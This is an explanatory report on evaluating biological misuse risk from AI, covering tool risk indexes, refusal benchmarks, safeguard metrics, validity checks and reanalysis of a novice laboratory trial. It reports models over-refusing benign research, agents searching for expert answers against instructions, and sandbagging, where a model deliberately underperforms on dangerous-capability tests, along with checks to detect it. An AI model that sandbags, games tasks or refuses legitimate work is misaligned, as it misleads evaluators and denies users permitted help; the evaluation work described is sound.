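Testing every biological model with this much care would take years. The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, from RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, helps evaluators choose which to test. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how the researchers defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the automation of experiments. They found 1,131 tools and selected 57 of the most advanced for assessment.

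The index rates each tool by what it can do that might help with misuse, how mature it is and how easily people can get it. The combined score places the tool in one of three bands. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, 13 of the 57 tools fell in the "Red" band, which indicates high concern, and 15 in "Amber", which calls for a case-by-case follow-up assessment. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Zakaria reports that over 60% of the Red tools are open source, so their developers can't recall them, and that most of the 57 had appeared in the 18 months before the research.

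The figure of nearly a quarter covers only the 57 tools the researchers picked because they were advanced, so it doesn't show what share of all biological AI tools are dangerous. The index gives no scores for the other 1,074, and many of those may be of little concern. The Frontier Model Forum, for instance, mostly sets aside tools for classification, interpretation and quality control, and concentrates on those that contribute to design or to planning experiments.

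A composite score also depends on how its designers combine the parts. Suppose experts rate two hypothetical tools from 1 to 5 on capability and availability.

| Tool | Capability | Availability | Sum | Product | Higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 |

Tool A is powerful but few people can obtain it, while tool B is moderately powerful and many people can use it. The two tie if the designers of the scoring system add each tool's ratings for power and availability. Tool B ranks higher if they multiply the ratings, and tool A ranks higher if they use only the larger one. The choice of rule reflects a view about which kind of tool is worse, which no experiment can settle.

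The ratings are also judgments rather than measurements. Two teams that run the same model on the same held-out data should get almost the same rank correlation, but two panels of experts could read the same description of a tool and reasonably disagree about its potential for misuse. A rating of 4 means more danger than a rating of 2, but not necessarily twice as much. Experts who rely on published descriptions may also repeat a developer's exaggerations, or miss a use that the developer never considered. If two panels rated the same tools independently, the results would show how much the bands depend on the choice of experts.

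Zakaria presents the index as a way to decide which tools deserve deeper assessment, and a rough ranking may still be enough for that. If the index wrongly places a tool in the Red band, evaluators lose some time. Ranking a dangerous tool too low is a bigger problem, because evaluators may not look at it again.

The index also goes out of date quickly. RAND is building a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, which will eventually search for new tools automatically and use a language model to help screen them before experts review them. Developers will be able to enter their tool's details into an online calculator that estimates its risk. RAND says the calculator will not serve as a safety certificate.

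### AI agents that run the tools

Most ratings and tests of biological models assume that the user knows how to run them. Lee and colleagues tested whether general-purpose AI agents could do some of that work for the user. The agents were built on seven models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and three open-weight models, and the researchers used the Global Risk Index to help choose the tasks.

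The first 61 questions were about which tool suits a given job. Thirty-two described a function, such as generating protein structures, and 29 described a project with some potential for harm. Each question had a multiple-choice version, with 53 tools to choose from, and a version with no options. On the multiple-choice questions about functions, six of the seven models scored above 80%. On the questions about projects, many scores fell to between 30% and 70%.

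Refusals explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly every question also did worse. The two sets contained different questions, and the second may have been harder, so the result doesn't prove that context makes the models perform worse.

Lee and colleagues then gave the agents two tools that the index had ranked as high priority. One of them, EVEscape, predicts which mutations could help a virus evade antibodies. The agents had to reproduce calculations from the tool's original publication, using proteins from two known viruses. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 mostly refused or ran into content filters. Many of the other models often succeeded, and their failures usually came from a single mistake in an otherwise reasonable attempt.

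The other tool was ESM3, which the agents used to redesign green fluorescent protein and an influenza protein. The researchers graded the agents' process rather than the resulting proteins, checking, for example, whether the agent had run the right parts of the software and whether the new sequence had a suitable length. Several models did well with the fluorescent protein, and the best open-weight models were about as reliable as the closed ones. The task was too simple to show whether the closed models were better at design.

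The researchers also varied how much biology they put in the instructions, to imitate users with different levels of knowledge. More detail helped agents with the fluorescent protein but made them noticeably worse with the influenza protein, possibly because it distracted them from a database they needed. A user's knowledge of biology may therefore be a poor predictor of how much an agent will help them.

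The concern is that AI agents could let people with a general background in the life sciences use tools that previously needed a specialist. Many of these tools have no simple interface, but an agent can find the right one, read its documentation, prepare the data and fix errors. GovAI describes this as raising the floor, and cites research in which LLM agents built their own process for designing functional nanobodies, which are small antibody-like proteins.

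Lee and colleagues' results support this argument only in part. The study probably understates what a person and an agent could do together, because nobody corrected the small slips that ruined many attempts. In one respect it may overstate what an agent could do alone, since the researchers had already downloaded the tools and installed the supporting software. The study also had no human comparison group, so it can't show how much an agent improves on what a novice could manage with a tutorial, or how close it comes to a specialist. A trial that gave non-specialists a harmless protein to redesign, some with an agent and some without, would test this more directly.

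### How far a design is from a working organism

Many researchers think that a design on a computer is still a long way from anything dangerous. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra, who co-wrote the RAND study, said that AI's biological capabilities were advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Someone has to make and test a designed protein, which may not fold as predicted, or may fold correctly and do nothing. In a pathogen, it also has to work as part of a living system. The Active Site trial showed that novices find even standard laboratory tasks very hard.

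Lee and colleagues agree that designs from current tools often need extensive filtering and laboratory screening. They cite experiments with safe proxies suggesting that the tools still have limited success in producing proteins that function and also evade DNA order screening.

The amount of laboratory work depends heavily on how often designs succeed. If one design in 100 works and the successes are independent, a laboratory must test about 300 designs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. If one in ten works, 29 are enough. Most novices could not test even 29 designs, but a small team of trained people might. This is why Lee and colleagues expect the risk to grow as tools need fewer attempts. They add that software that filters out bad designs could have the same effect, even if the design tool did not improve.

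The working bacterial viruses and nanobodies show that skilled researchers can already turn computer designs into working biological products in some harmless cases. They don't show that a less skilled person could do the same, or that the methods would work for a human pathogen. Evaluators could track some of the tools' progress by giving each new generation the same harmless design problem and counting how many designs a laboratory has to make for each one that works.

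## Testing the safeguards around a model

Unlike most tools that design proteins, general-purpose models can refuse a request. Developers train them to decline dangerous requests, and the companies that host them add filters that can block a request before the model replies. A safeguard test measures how often these protections prevent the model from giving harmful help, and how often they interfere with legitimate work.

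A refusal does not show whether a model could have answered the question, so two models with the same score could pose very different risks if their safeguards failed. SecureBio therefore tests unreleased models in a form as close as possible to the release version, and also asks developers for versions without safety filters or safety training.

### How refusal benchmarks work

A refusal benchmark is a fixed set of requests, some of which a model should refuse and some of which it should answer. It needs both kinds because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the requests it should refuse.

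Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) sorted 542 requests into three sets in *BioTIER*. The first has 249 requests about a narrow group of the most dangerous topics, and they think models should refuse these for all general users. The second has 149 requests about dual-use research that verified scientists might need but the public doesn't. The third has 144 harmless requests, many of them for common knowledge about risky subjects, to test where models start refusing. They gave each model every request ten times. Three LLMs then decided by majority vote whether each reply contained what the user had asked for, and a reply that did counted as an answer even if it included warnings.

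*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses 141 requests about protein design, in 47 groups of three. Within a group, the task stays the same and only the target protein changes. The target is a harmless human protein in the "benign" version, a protein from a more dangerous organism in the "borderline" version, and one linked to a tightly regulated pathogen or a toxin in the "dual-use" version. If a model answers the benign version and refuses the dual-use version, the target is very likely the reason.

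*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents instead of chatbots. It includes 61 "Routine" tasks adapted from published research and 46 "Red-Team" tasks, fictional scenarios that resemble real research but conceal a hazard that an agent has to understand the biology to notice.

| Benchmark | Higher-risk requests | Benign requests | Systems tested | Refusal of higher-risk requests | Refusal of benign requests |
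|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER | 398 | 144 | 52 | 5.6% to 96.4% | About 0% to 23.7% |
| RefusalBench | 47 (plus 47 borderline) | 47 | 19 | 0% to 100% | 0% to 91.5% |
| BioSecBench-Refusal | 46 | 61 | 16 | 1% to 62% | 7% to 74% |

Developers disagree about what a model should refuse. In BioTIER, Anthropic's larger models refused high-risk requests most often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, at 96.4%, but it also refused almost a quarter of the harmless requests, while most other models answered more than 98% of them.

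The benchmarks also give different results for the same model. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 21% of the harmless requests in BioTIER and 77% of those in RefusalBench. Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall refusal rate in RefusalBench, at 94.6%, but refused fewer than 30% of BioTIER's high-risk requests. Differences in the requests, the settings or the service each team used to access the model could explain these gaps. Readers can therefore learn little from a company's low false-alarm rate unless the company also says which requests it used.

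Wintermute and colleagues found that most systems refused routine research more often than tasks with a concealed hazard. The study's design partly explains this, since the routine tasks contain many words that filters are likely to flag. They also point out that these tasks are not perfectly safe, and that a developer could reasonably refuse some of them. Still, the result suggests that current safeguards respond more to a request's wording than to the biology behind it.

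Most of those refusals came from the provider's filter, not the model. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model itself declined another 4%. When the researchers asked agents to judge whether a task was acceptable rather than do it, GPT-5.5 and Grok recognised the hazard in the equivalent of seven to nine of the 46 Red-Team tasks, up from six. This small gain could be due to chance.

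Providers can change a filter without changing the model or its name. Marshall and colleagues tested four leading models in May 2026 and again on 2 July. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on high-risk requests rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%. Claude Opus 4.8's stayed at about 95%. The provider's filter accounted for almost none of Gemini's refusals in May and almost all of them in July. A safeguard score may therefore be wrong within weeks, whereas a capability score for a fixed model stays valid for as long as people use that model.

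### Why refusal rates can mislead

Weidener and colleagues argue that ranking models by how often they refuse gives the wrong order, because a high rate may come from refusing dangerous requests or from refusing everything. They prefer Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing:

J = (share of dual-use requests refused) − (share of benign requests refused)

J is 1 for a model that refuses every dual-use request and no benign ones, and 0 for a model that refuses both kinds equally often, such as one that refuses everything or nothing.

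| Model | Overall refusal | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 |

Grok 4.20 has the highest J of the 19 models, although six others refuse more often. Kimi K2.6 refuses the most but barely distinguishes between the two kinds of request. Opus 4.7 refuses more than Opus 4.5, and all of the increase is on benign and borderline requests, because Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use one.

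J's own weakness is that someone has to decide what a model should refuse. The dual-use requests in RefusalBench describe legitimate research, so a model that answers them may be following a reasonable policy. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests with an openly harmful aim. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused those 96% of the time, and its J rises from 0.13 to 0.92 if they replace the dual-use requests in the formula. That makes it one of the best models in the study, just behind Grok.

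A yes-or-no score also hides partial answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave partial, hedged help with 64% of the dual-use requests, and eight other models gave such help with at least 10% while refusing fewer than half. Nobody has assessed whether those answers contained anything dangerous. Marshall and colleagues face the same problem, since their jury checks whether a reply has the requested content but not whether it is correct or usable. They describe BioTIER as a measure of refusal policy, not of how much a reply would help someone.

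### How many false alarms a filter causes

Benchmarks contain similar numbers of harmful and benign requests, but in real use almost all requests are benign. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and blocks 1% of benign ones. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful and the filter catches 95 of them. It also blocks 9,999 of the 999,900 benign requests, or about 105 for each harmful request it catches.

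Catching more of the harmful requests hardly changes this ratio. If the filter caught 99% of them, it would still block 101 benign requests for each harmful one it caught. Reducing the share of benign requests it blocks from 1% to 0.1% instead would lower the ratio to about 11 to 1.

J does not account for how rare harmful requests are. The filter in the example has a high J of 0.94. A second filter that caught 90% of harmful requests and blocked 0.1% of benign ones would have a lower J, about 0.90, but in the same million requests it would block about 9,000 fewer benign ones and miss five more harmful ones. The first filter is probably the better choice if a single harmful answer could contribute to a pandemic, and the second if harmful answers would reveal little beyond textbook material.

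False alarms mostly affect the minority of users who ask about pathogens. A filter that blocks 1% of all benign requests might block a large share of a virologist's. False alarms also disrupt agents more than chatbots, because one refusal can end a whole task. If a filter had a 1% chance of blocking each step, independently of the others, it would stop about 40% of tasks with 50 steps.

### Ordinary requests and determined attackers

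BioTIER and RefusalBench both measure how models respond to people who simply ask. Neither tests whether safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, so a model that refuses 96% of requests in a benchmark might do much worse against a skilled attacker. Developers study this with red-teaming, in which experts act as attackers and the developer measures how much risk remains. The Frontier Model Forum notes that these exercises depend on how the experts and the model interact. That makes them more realistic than a fixed list of questions but harder to repeat, and a result may depend on who took part and for how long. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) makes no claim about which combination of safeguards is best, because measuring their resilience is still an active area of research.

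### Measuring uplift with safeguards on

Active Site ran its laboratory trial with the safety classifiers off, but developers also need to know how much help a model still gives when its safeguards are working.

*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) proposes measuring everything that happens between a user's request and the answer they receive. It reports four results separately: accuracy on ordinary biology questions, correct answers delivered on hazardous ones, the share of legitimate requests that the safeguards interfere with, and how much more often they interfere with dual-use requests than with matching benign ones. Mahato calls this last difference selectivity.

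The method also separates the provider's own refusals from the effect of any filter that another company adds. Total selectivity is the provider's selectivity plus the added filter's contribution. In one test with a Claude Opus model, the provider's refusals alone gave a selectivity of 55.3 percentage points. One added filter lowered this by 4.3 points, and another did not change it. Someone who looked only at the final refusals would have concluded that both filters worked well.

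An added filter can't undo a provider's refusals. Mahato set a limit of 20% on interference with legitimate requests, but Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% of one set of legitimate questions before any other filter was applied, so no added filter could have met the limit. In a later test with 104 new pairs of requests, the two Opus configurations still refused harmful requests more often than benign ones, but both failed to meet the limit.

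Despite its name, the study measures changes in benchmark results rather than in what people can do. Mahato also couldn't tell how much harmful content remained in the delivered answers, because none of the automated graders passed the study's reliability checks.

A trial could measure how the safeguards affect people's success rates by comparing three groups: one with only the internet, one with the model as sold and one with the model's safeguards off. If their success rates were 6%, 7% and 12%, the safeguards would have removed five of the six percentage points of uplift. But a trial would need about 7,500 people per group to distinguish 7% from 6% with the usual 80% power, so researchers would probably have to use easier tasks or graded scores.

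### A proposed common standard

Because there are many possible measures, each developer can choose the ones that suit it. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published in June 2026, says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. It makes seven recommendations under four principles.

| Principle | Recommendations | What developers would do |
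|---|---|---|
| Comparability across companies | 1–2 | Report results on shared benchmarks, by category of biological risk and with false-alarm rates; report in a standard way how robust the safeguards are and what the model can do if they fail |
| Accounting for the deployment environment | 3 | Assess safeguards for each major way of offering the model, not once per model |
| Treating safeguards as dynamic | 4–5 | State how requirements will tighten as biological uplift increases; report how they reassess safeguards after new findings |
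| Preserving legitimate scientific use | 6–7 | Give vetted researchers trusted access; add other oversight where this relaxes the model's restrictions |

The refusal benchmarks support several of these ideas. In BioTIER, one theme made up more than 40% of the high-risk requests that each of the four strictest models answered. Marshall and colleagues don't name the theme, for safety reasons. A breakdown by category would reveal this gap, which an overall score would hide. The changes between May and July also show why a company should repeat its tests after release.

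GovAI acknowledges that current evaluations focus on the model and neglect other protections, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine results for the model and these protections to indicate which kinds of attacker a deployment can resist. Combining them will require judgement, since nobody knows how many missed requests a good monitoring system makes up for. The proposal has not been formally peer reviewed.

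SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* gives an example of what happens without a standard. When Anthropic released its Fable model to the public, people feared that someone could bypass its safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. According to SecureBio, government officials improvised and raised their concerns informally.

### Models that anyone can alter

Most of GovAI's recommendations assume that a company controls access to its model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control, because anyone can download the model and change it. A refusal benchmark measures only the version the developer released, and filters on the developer's website don't apply to copies run elsewhere.

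In BioTIER, no open-weight model refused more than about 47% of the high-risk requests, and even a 100% refusal rate would be weak evidence of safety. RAND reported in 2026 that the open-weight models it tested were about as capable as leading closed ones and that their built-in safeguards offered little lasting protection.

Evaluators should assume that an open-weight model's refusals will not last, and test what the model can do without them. If the developer left hazardous material out of the training data, as Evo 2's developers did, evaluators should also check whether further training gives the model the capability it lacked. Steph Guerra of RAND says that tamper-resistant safeguards would be ideal, but that it's unclear whether researchers will ever achieve them.

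A provider can replace a hosted model's weak filter the same day, but the developer of an open-weight model can't recall the model once it's released. The developer therefore needs to finish these tests before release and allow for improvements that users may make later.

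## Checking whether a method measures what it claims to

Developers can finish every test before a release and still learn little if the tests measure the wrong thing. Validation means finding out what a score tells evaluators about the ability being tested. Psychologists developed most of the methods to check exams and personality tests, and evaluators can apply them to AI by asking five questions. Do the tasks require the intended ability? Do repeated runs and different raters agree? Do related tests agree? Does the score predict performance outside the test? Does the result hold for other people and tasks? According to NTI, published biological evaluations differ in how well their tasks capture the intended ability and in how consistent their scores are.

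### Does the task require the intended ability?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers had in mind. Evaluators can check it by writing down what the ability involves, asking experts which tasks require it, and looking for ways to score well without it. Suppose a multiple-choice benchmark is meant to measure whether a model can work out why an experiment failed. Evaluators could show the model the answer options without the description of the experiment. If the model still gets most questions right, it is probably picking up patterns in how people write wrong answers.

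*AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* (Jung, 2026) describes a benchmark that Jung and two colleagues built from about 9,100 scientific questions already answered in expert medical reviews. An agent has to search the web, weigh the studies it finds and write a conclusion, which the researchers compare with the experts' own. The logs showed agents looking for the expert reviews, although they had been instructed not to. An agent that finds the review can match its conclusion without weighing the studies, so its success wouldn't show that it can weigh evidence.

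### Do runs, raters and related tests agree?

Reliability is the consistency of a score when nothing relevant has changed. Evaluators can easily rerun a benchmark, but they rarely repeat a trial with people. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists nine public uplift evaluations, including two Anthropic trials that come close to a repeat. Participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet multiplied their scores by 2.1 in one trial and 1.5 in the other. Only the first result was statistically significant. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, neither report gave the number of participants, so readers can't tell whether chance alone could explain the difference between the two results.

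Agreement between raters needs a correction for chance. Suppose two experts each pass 90 of 100 written protocols and give the same verdict on 82. That sounds good, but two people who passed 90% of protocols at random would also be expected to agree on 82, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that allows for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The two experts have a kappa of 0. If they had agreed on 94 protocols, their kappa would be 0.12/0.18, or about 0.67.

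LLM graders need the same check. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints to judge research ideas that LLMs had derived from their papers, and 6,749 did so. Automated graders, including the best available models, agreed only weakly with the scientists. A small model trained on the scientists' ratings beat the leading models by up to 27%. Judging whether an idea is novel or likely to be true is partly a matter of taste, so LLM graders may agree better with experts when they mark a protocol against a rubric. Evaluators would still have to measure that agreement for each new rubric.

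If two benchmarks both measure practical virology, models that do well on one should do well on the other. Psychologists call this convergent validity. It is weak evidence on its own, because better models do better at almost everything, and Vaccaro and colleagues cite research showing that scores on safety benchmarks often track general capability. Analysts can allow for this with a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two scores are related among models of equal general ability:

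*r*₁₂.₃ = (*r*₁₂ − *r*₁₃*r*₂₃) / √((1 − *r*₁₃²)(1 − *r*₂₃²))

Suppose scores 1 and 2 come from the two virology benchmarks, score 3 comes from a mathematics exam, and the virology scores correlate with each other at 0.9. If each virology score correlates with the mathematics score at 0.8, the partial correlation is 0.72, so the virology benchmarks share something that mathematics doesn't explain. If each correlates with mathematics at 0.95, the partial correlation is about −0.03, and the two benchmarks may be measuring little more than a model's general ability.

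Even with better reporting, evaluators still need to check what their methods measure. NTI points out that full reporting can show whether two results differ because the evaluators tested different systems or used different procedures, but not whether two methods measure the same ability.

### Does the score predict anything outside the test?

A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast performance elsewhere. Liu and colleagues, who built ABC-Bench, checked one of its tasks in a laboratory. An LLM wrote code for a liquid-handling robot to join pieces of DNA, and the researchers ran the code on a real machine. All three runs produced the right DNA, which was better than the LLM's record in simulation. The researchers think it did worse in simulation because it did not always check its own work there, whereas in the laboratory they kept running the code and returning the error messages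 to the model until none remained. The benchmark therefore understated what the model could do with a little help. Three successes out of three are encouraging, but a model with a true success rate of only 37% would still achieve them 5% of the time.

A model's score is a poorer guide to what a novice will achieve with it. In May 2026, Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported that the latest LLMs scored 55% to 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test on their own, about twice what novices using LLMs had scored. The novices probably used older models, which would explain part of the difference.

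Noise can also hide a real relationship between a benchmark and a trial. The correlation that researchers observe is roughly

*r*(observed) = *r*(true) × √(benchmark reliability × trial reliability)

Suppose the true correlation is 0.8, the benchmark's reliability is 0.9 and the trial's is 0.5. The observed correlation would be about 0.54, and researchers might wrongly dismiss a good benchmark. They can make a trial more reliable by measuring outcomes that more people achieve, such as success on single tasks, though Active Site notes that these outcomes are a less direct proxy for end-to-end success.

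Nobody is allowed to test performance on the dangerous tasks that matter most, so Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to validate harmless tasks as proxies for them. Experts describe each task with 18 numbers that rate features such as how much expertise it needs and how easily other people could detect it. A formula turns two tasks' numbers into a similarity score. Researchers then measure uplift on pairs of tasks to learn how similar two tasks must be for uplift on one to predict uplift on the other.

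In their worked example, a proxy with a similarity of 0.78 has an 88% chance of being valid. They chose the parameters only as an illustration, and a task with a similarity of zero would still have a 68% chance. The standard for validity is also low, because a proxy meets it if its uplift has a correlation of 0.25 with the real task's, which would explain about 6% of the variation. Elsewhere in the paper they ask for a proxy to explain 25%, which needs a correlation of about 0.5. The approach seems worth trying, but only data from many pairs of tasks could show where to set the threshold.

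Evaluators also need to know whether a result applies to other people and places. Scale AI, which worked on the computer-based novice study, argues that risk depends on how effectively people work with LLMs as well as on what the models can do, and that evaluators should move from single questions to interactive tasks. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs points out that written protocols need adapting to local equipment, materials and expertise, so a plan that a grader scores perfectly may fail in a different laboratory. Evaluators can test whether a result applies more widely by repeating the study with a new group, site or task and predicting the outcome beforehand.

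### Why a low score can mislead

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* treats most scores as lower limits on what a model can do. Web search and other tools, additional training on biological data and better instructions can all raise performance substantially, and a motivated user may put in more effort than an evaluator who has a week to test the model before release. Evaluators can reduce the risk of underestimating a model by trying several kinds of help and recording the score after each. If a model scores 30% with plain instructions, 45% with tools and 46% with tools and extra training, it may be close to its limit. If it scores 60% with tools and extra training, the evaluators have no reason to think they have reached that limit.

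More effort may not help if the model deliberately does badly on the test, which researchers call sandbagging. Some models can detect when they are being tested, which could make this possible. SecureBio describes sandbagging as an increasingly relevant problem that nobody has conclusively solved. Developers can also have an incentive to get low scores, because a low score can spare them the cost of stricter safeguards. SecureBio says it is easy to imagine a company suppressing a model's performance on a dangerous-capability test while the underlying capability keeps growing.

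A few checks can detect deliberate underperformance when it is crude. On 100 four-option questions, random guessing should get about 25 right, and would get 10 or fewer right less than once in 5,000 attempts. A model that scores 10 can almost certainly identify many of the correct answers and is avoiding them. Evaluators can also compare hazardous questions with harmless ones of equal difficulty. A lower score on the hazardous questions may indicate deliberate underperformance, but refusals or gaps in the training data could also cause it. A model that underperformed only enough to keep its scores believable on both sets would pass these checks.

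A stronger check is to test whether a method can find an ability that evaluators know a model has. They could train ten copies of a model to hide a harmless skill, such as planning experiments with yeast, and ask a second team to bring it out without knowing how it was hidden. If the second team recovers the skill in six of the ten copies, its methods detect that kind of concealment about 60% of the time. The rate might differ for a model that learned to hide an ability without anyone intending it to.

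### What a pass leaves uncertain

A low score is more reassuring when the test has a higher detection rate. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models have a dangerous capability. A test with a specificity of 80% correctly clears 640 of the 800 models without it. If the test detects 90% of the capable models, it wrongly clears the other 20, so the chance that a model that passes is capable is 20/660, or about 3%.

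Suppose weak elicitation or sandbagging lowers the detection rate to 60%. The test then wrongly clears 80 capable models, and the chance that a cleared model is capable rises to 80/720, or about 11%. If a developer reports only that its model passed, readers can't tell which of these cases applies.

A second test helps if it has different weaknesses. If two independent tests each detected 60% of capable models and had a specificity of 80%, passing the second as well as the first would lower the chance that a model is capable from 11% to about 6%. If the tests always gave the same result, perhaps because both relied on the same kind of questions and instructions, the chance would stay at 11%.

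Even 3% may be too high. SecureBio stresses that wrongly ruling out a capability does far more harm than a false alarm. If missing a capability were 100 times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, a developer should add the safeguards whenever the remaining chance that the model has the capability was above 1/101, or about 1%. To bring that chance down to 1% in this example, a single test would have to detect about 97% of capable models. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing about 100 models known to have the capability, without a miss. Nobody has such a collection, so there is good reason to be suspicious of precise claims about rule-out tests.

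Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing for trials. Researchers decide in advance how large an effect would be worrying, then check whether the data exclude it. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect of safety concern. The Active Site trial's main result excludes an uplift that large, but not a doubling. Vaccaro and colleagues also want trials to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect, rather than the usual 80%, because missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

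### Where the Active Site participants went wrong

The Active Site trial may have found a small effect because novices lacked the manual skill to use good advice, or because the advice was bad. Benchmarks that test a model's advice would predict uplift poorly in the first case and better in the second. The trial's organiser, writing for METR (2026), had noted that one problem for future studies is the difficulty of finding wrong advice in hundreds of pages of transcripts.

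On 6 November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues published an analysis by SecureBio and RAND that addressed this problem. They used the study's records to reconstruct what participants had done, and read the participants' conversations with the LLMs. They began with the DNA-assembly task because its first step can be done entirely at a computer. Participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a bank of 17 and choose a suitable method for joining them. A wrong choice guaranteed failure, an LLM with enough context should have been able to help, and the participants' notebooks showed what they had chosen.

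The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having requested the right ones. Only 12 of them went on to make the correct DNA, so laboratory skill looked like the main obstacle. But many participants had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues instead coded the pieces each person used in their last attempt, which changed the results considerably.

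| What happened to the 77 people with LLMs | Number |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Had a workable design but did not make the correct DNA | 17 |
| Made the correct DNA | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a design that could not have worked. Of the 29 with a workable design, 12 (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% of the 56 in the original coding. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be from about 25% to 60%.

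If all 60 had used a workable design and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people, or 32% of the LLM group, would have made the correct DNA, compared with the 18% of the internet group who did. This estimate is optimistic, because people who chose the right design may also have been more careful in the lab. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the others would have failed anyway.

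Some participants may have ignored good advice or never asked for any, so the 31 unworkable designs are not a count of wrong answers from LLMs. But the transcripts showed that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A novice has little chance of noticing such an error before the experiment fails. The mid-2025 models also answered badly written questions much worse than newer ones, which is a serious weakness in an assistant for beginners.

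Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models' advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. For the DNA task, a 2025 model recommended the wrong pieces and method, while a 2026 model got both right. The researchers conclude that future trials could find more uplift.

Their results weaken one common argument about tacit knowledge. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, note that people use the term for any know-how that laboratory work requires. Some observers had taken the Active Site result as proof that novices fail because they lack such know-how. On this task, at least, more people failed because they made a wrong choice at the computer than because they couldn't carry out a workable design. Manual skill still mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable design failed.

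Models may give better advice on this choice and still be unable to plan the whole procedure. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can design complete workflows for assembling and copying DNA. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest system in the study, scored 30.6% overall and passed 27% of its attempts to develop a protocol. Even with ten attempts at each of the 50 protocol tasks, it left 14 unsolved, and a novice with ten different protocols would also need to know which one to trust. The models could handle many of the individual operations but did not reliably combine them, and the cause was rarely a lack of basic knowledge.

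Nobody has yet shown that the improved advice leads to better results in a laboratory. Researchers could test this by giving a correct design to randomly chosen novices at the start of a trial. If their success rate were close to 41%, bad advice would explain much of the original result. If it were closer to 20%, the people who chose correctly in 2025 were probably just more capable.

### Using a few trials to calibrate many benchmarks

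Vaccine researchers often can't wait to see who falls ill, so they measure "correlates of protection", which are antibodies or other signs in the blood that predict whether someone is protected. SecureBio proposes looking for "correlates of uplift", meaning benchmark results that predict how much a model would help people in a laboratory. Evaluators could then estimate the uplift from a new model in days, without another trial.

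Evaluators first record in detail how people in a trial use AI. They then identify where the model's advice helped or failed and look for benchmark tasks that test the same thing. If one model led people into a common mistake and another didn't, the difference should also appear in the models' scores on those tasks. If no benchmark covers the mistake, evaluators can write one. The reanalysis of the DNA task provides much of what this requires, but it would still have to show that people get better results in the lab when they use models that give better advice.

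Vaccaro and colleagues propose a formula for the final step:

U = β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

U is the uplift, defined here as people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it. BM₁ to BMₙ are a model's scores on *n* benchmarks, and each β is a weight, the amount the predicted uplift changes when the corresponding score rises by one point. Researchers would estimate the weights from past trials, then enter a new model's scores to predict its uplift. They would run another trial only as a spot check or if the predicted uplift passed a threshold set in advance.

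Fitting the formula reliably takes many trials. With three benchmarks and only three trials, the formula can usually match the results perfectly even if the uplift figures are random numbers. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten observations per weight, so three benchmarks would need 30 trials. If each cost as much as Active Site's, they would cost $57 million in total, and at two a year they would take 15 years.

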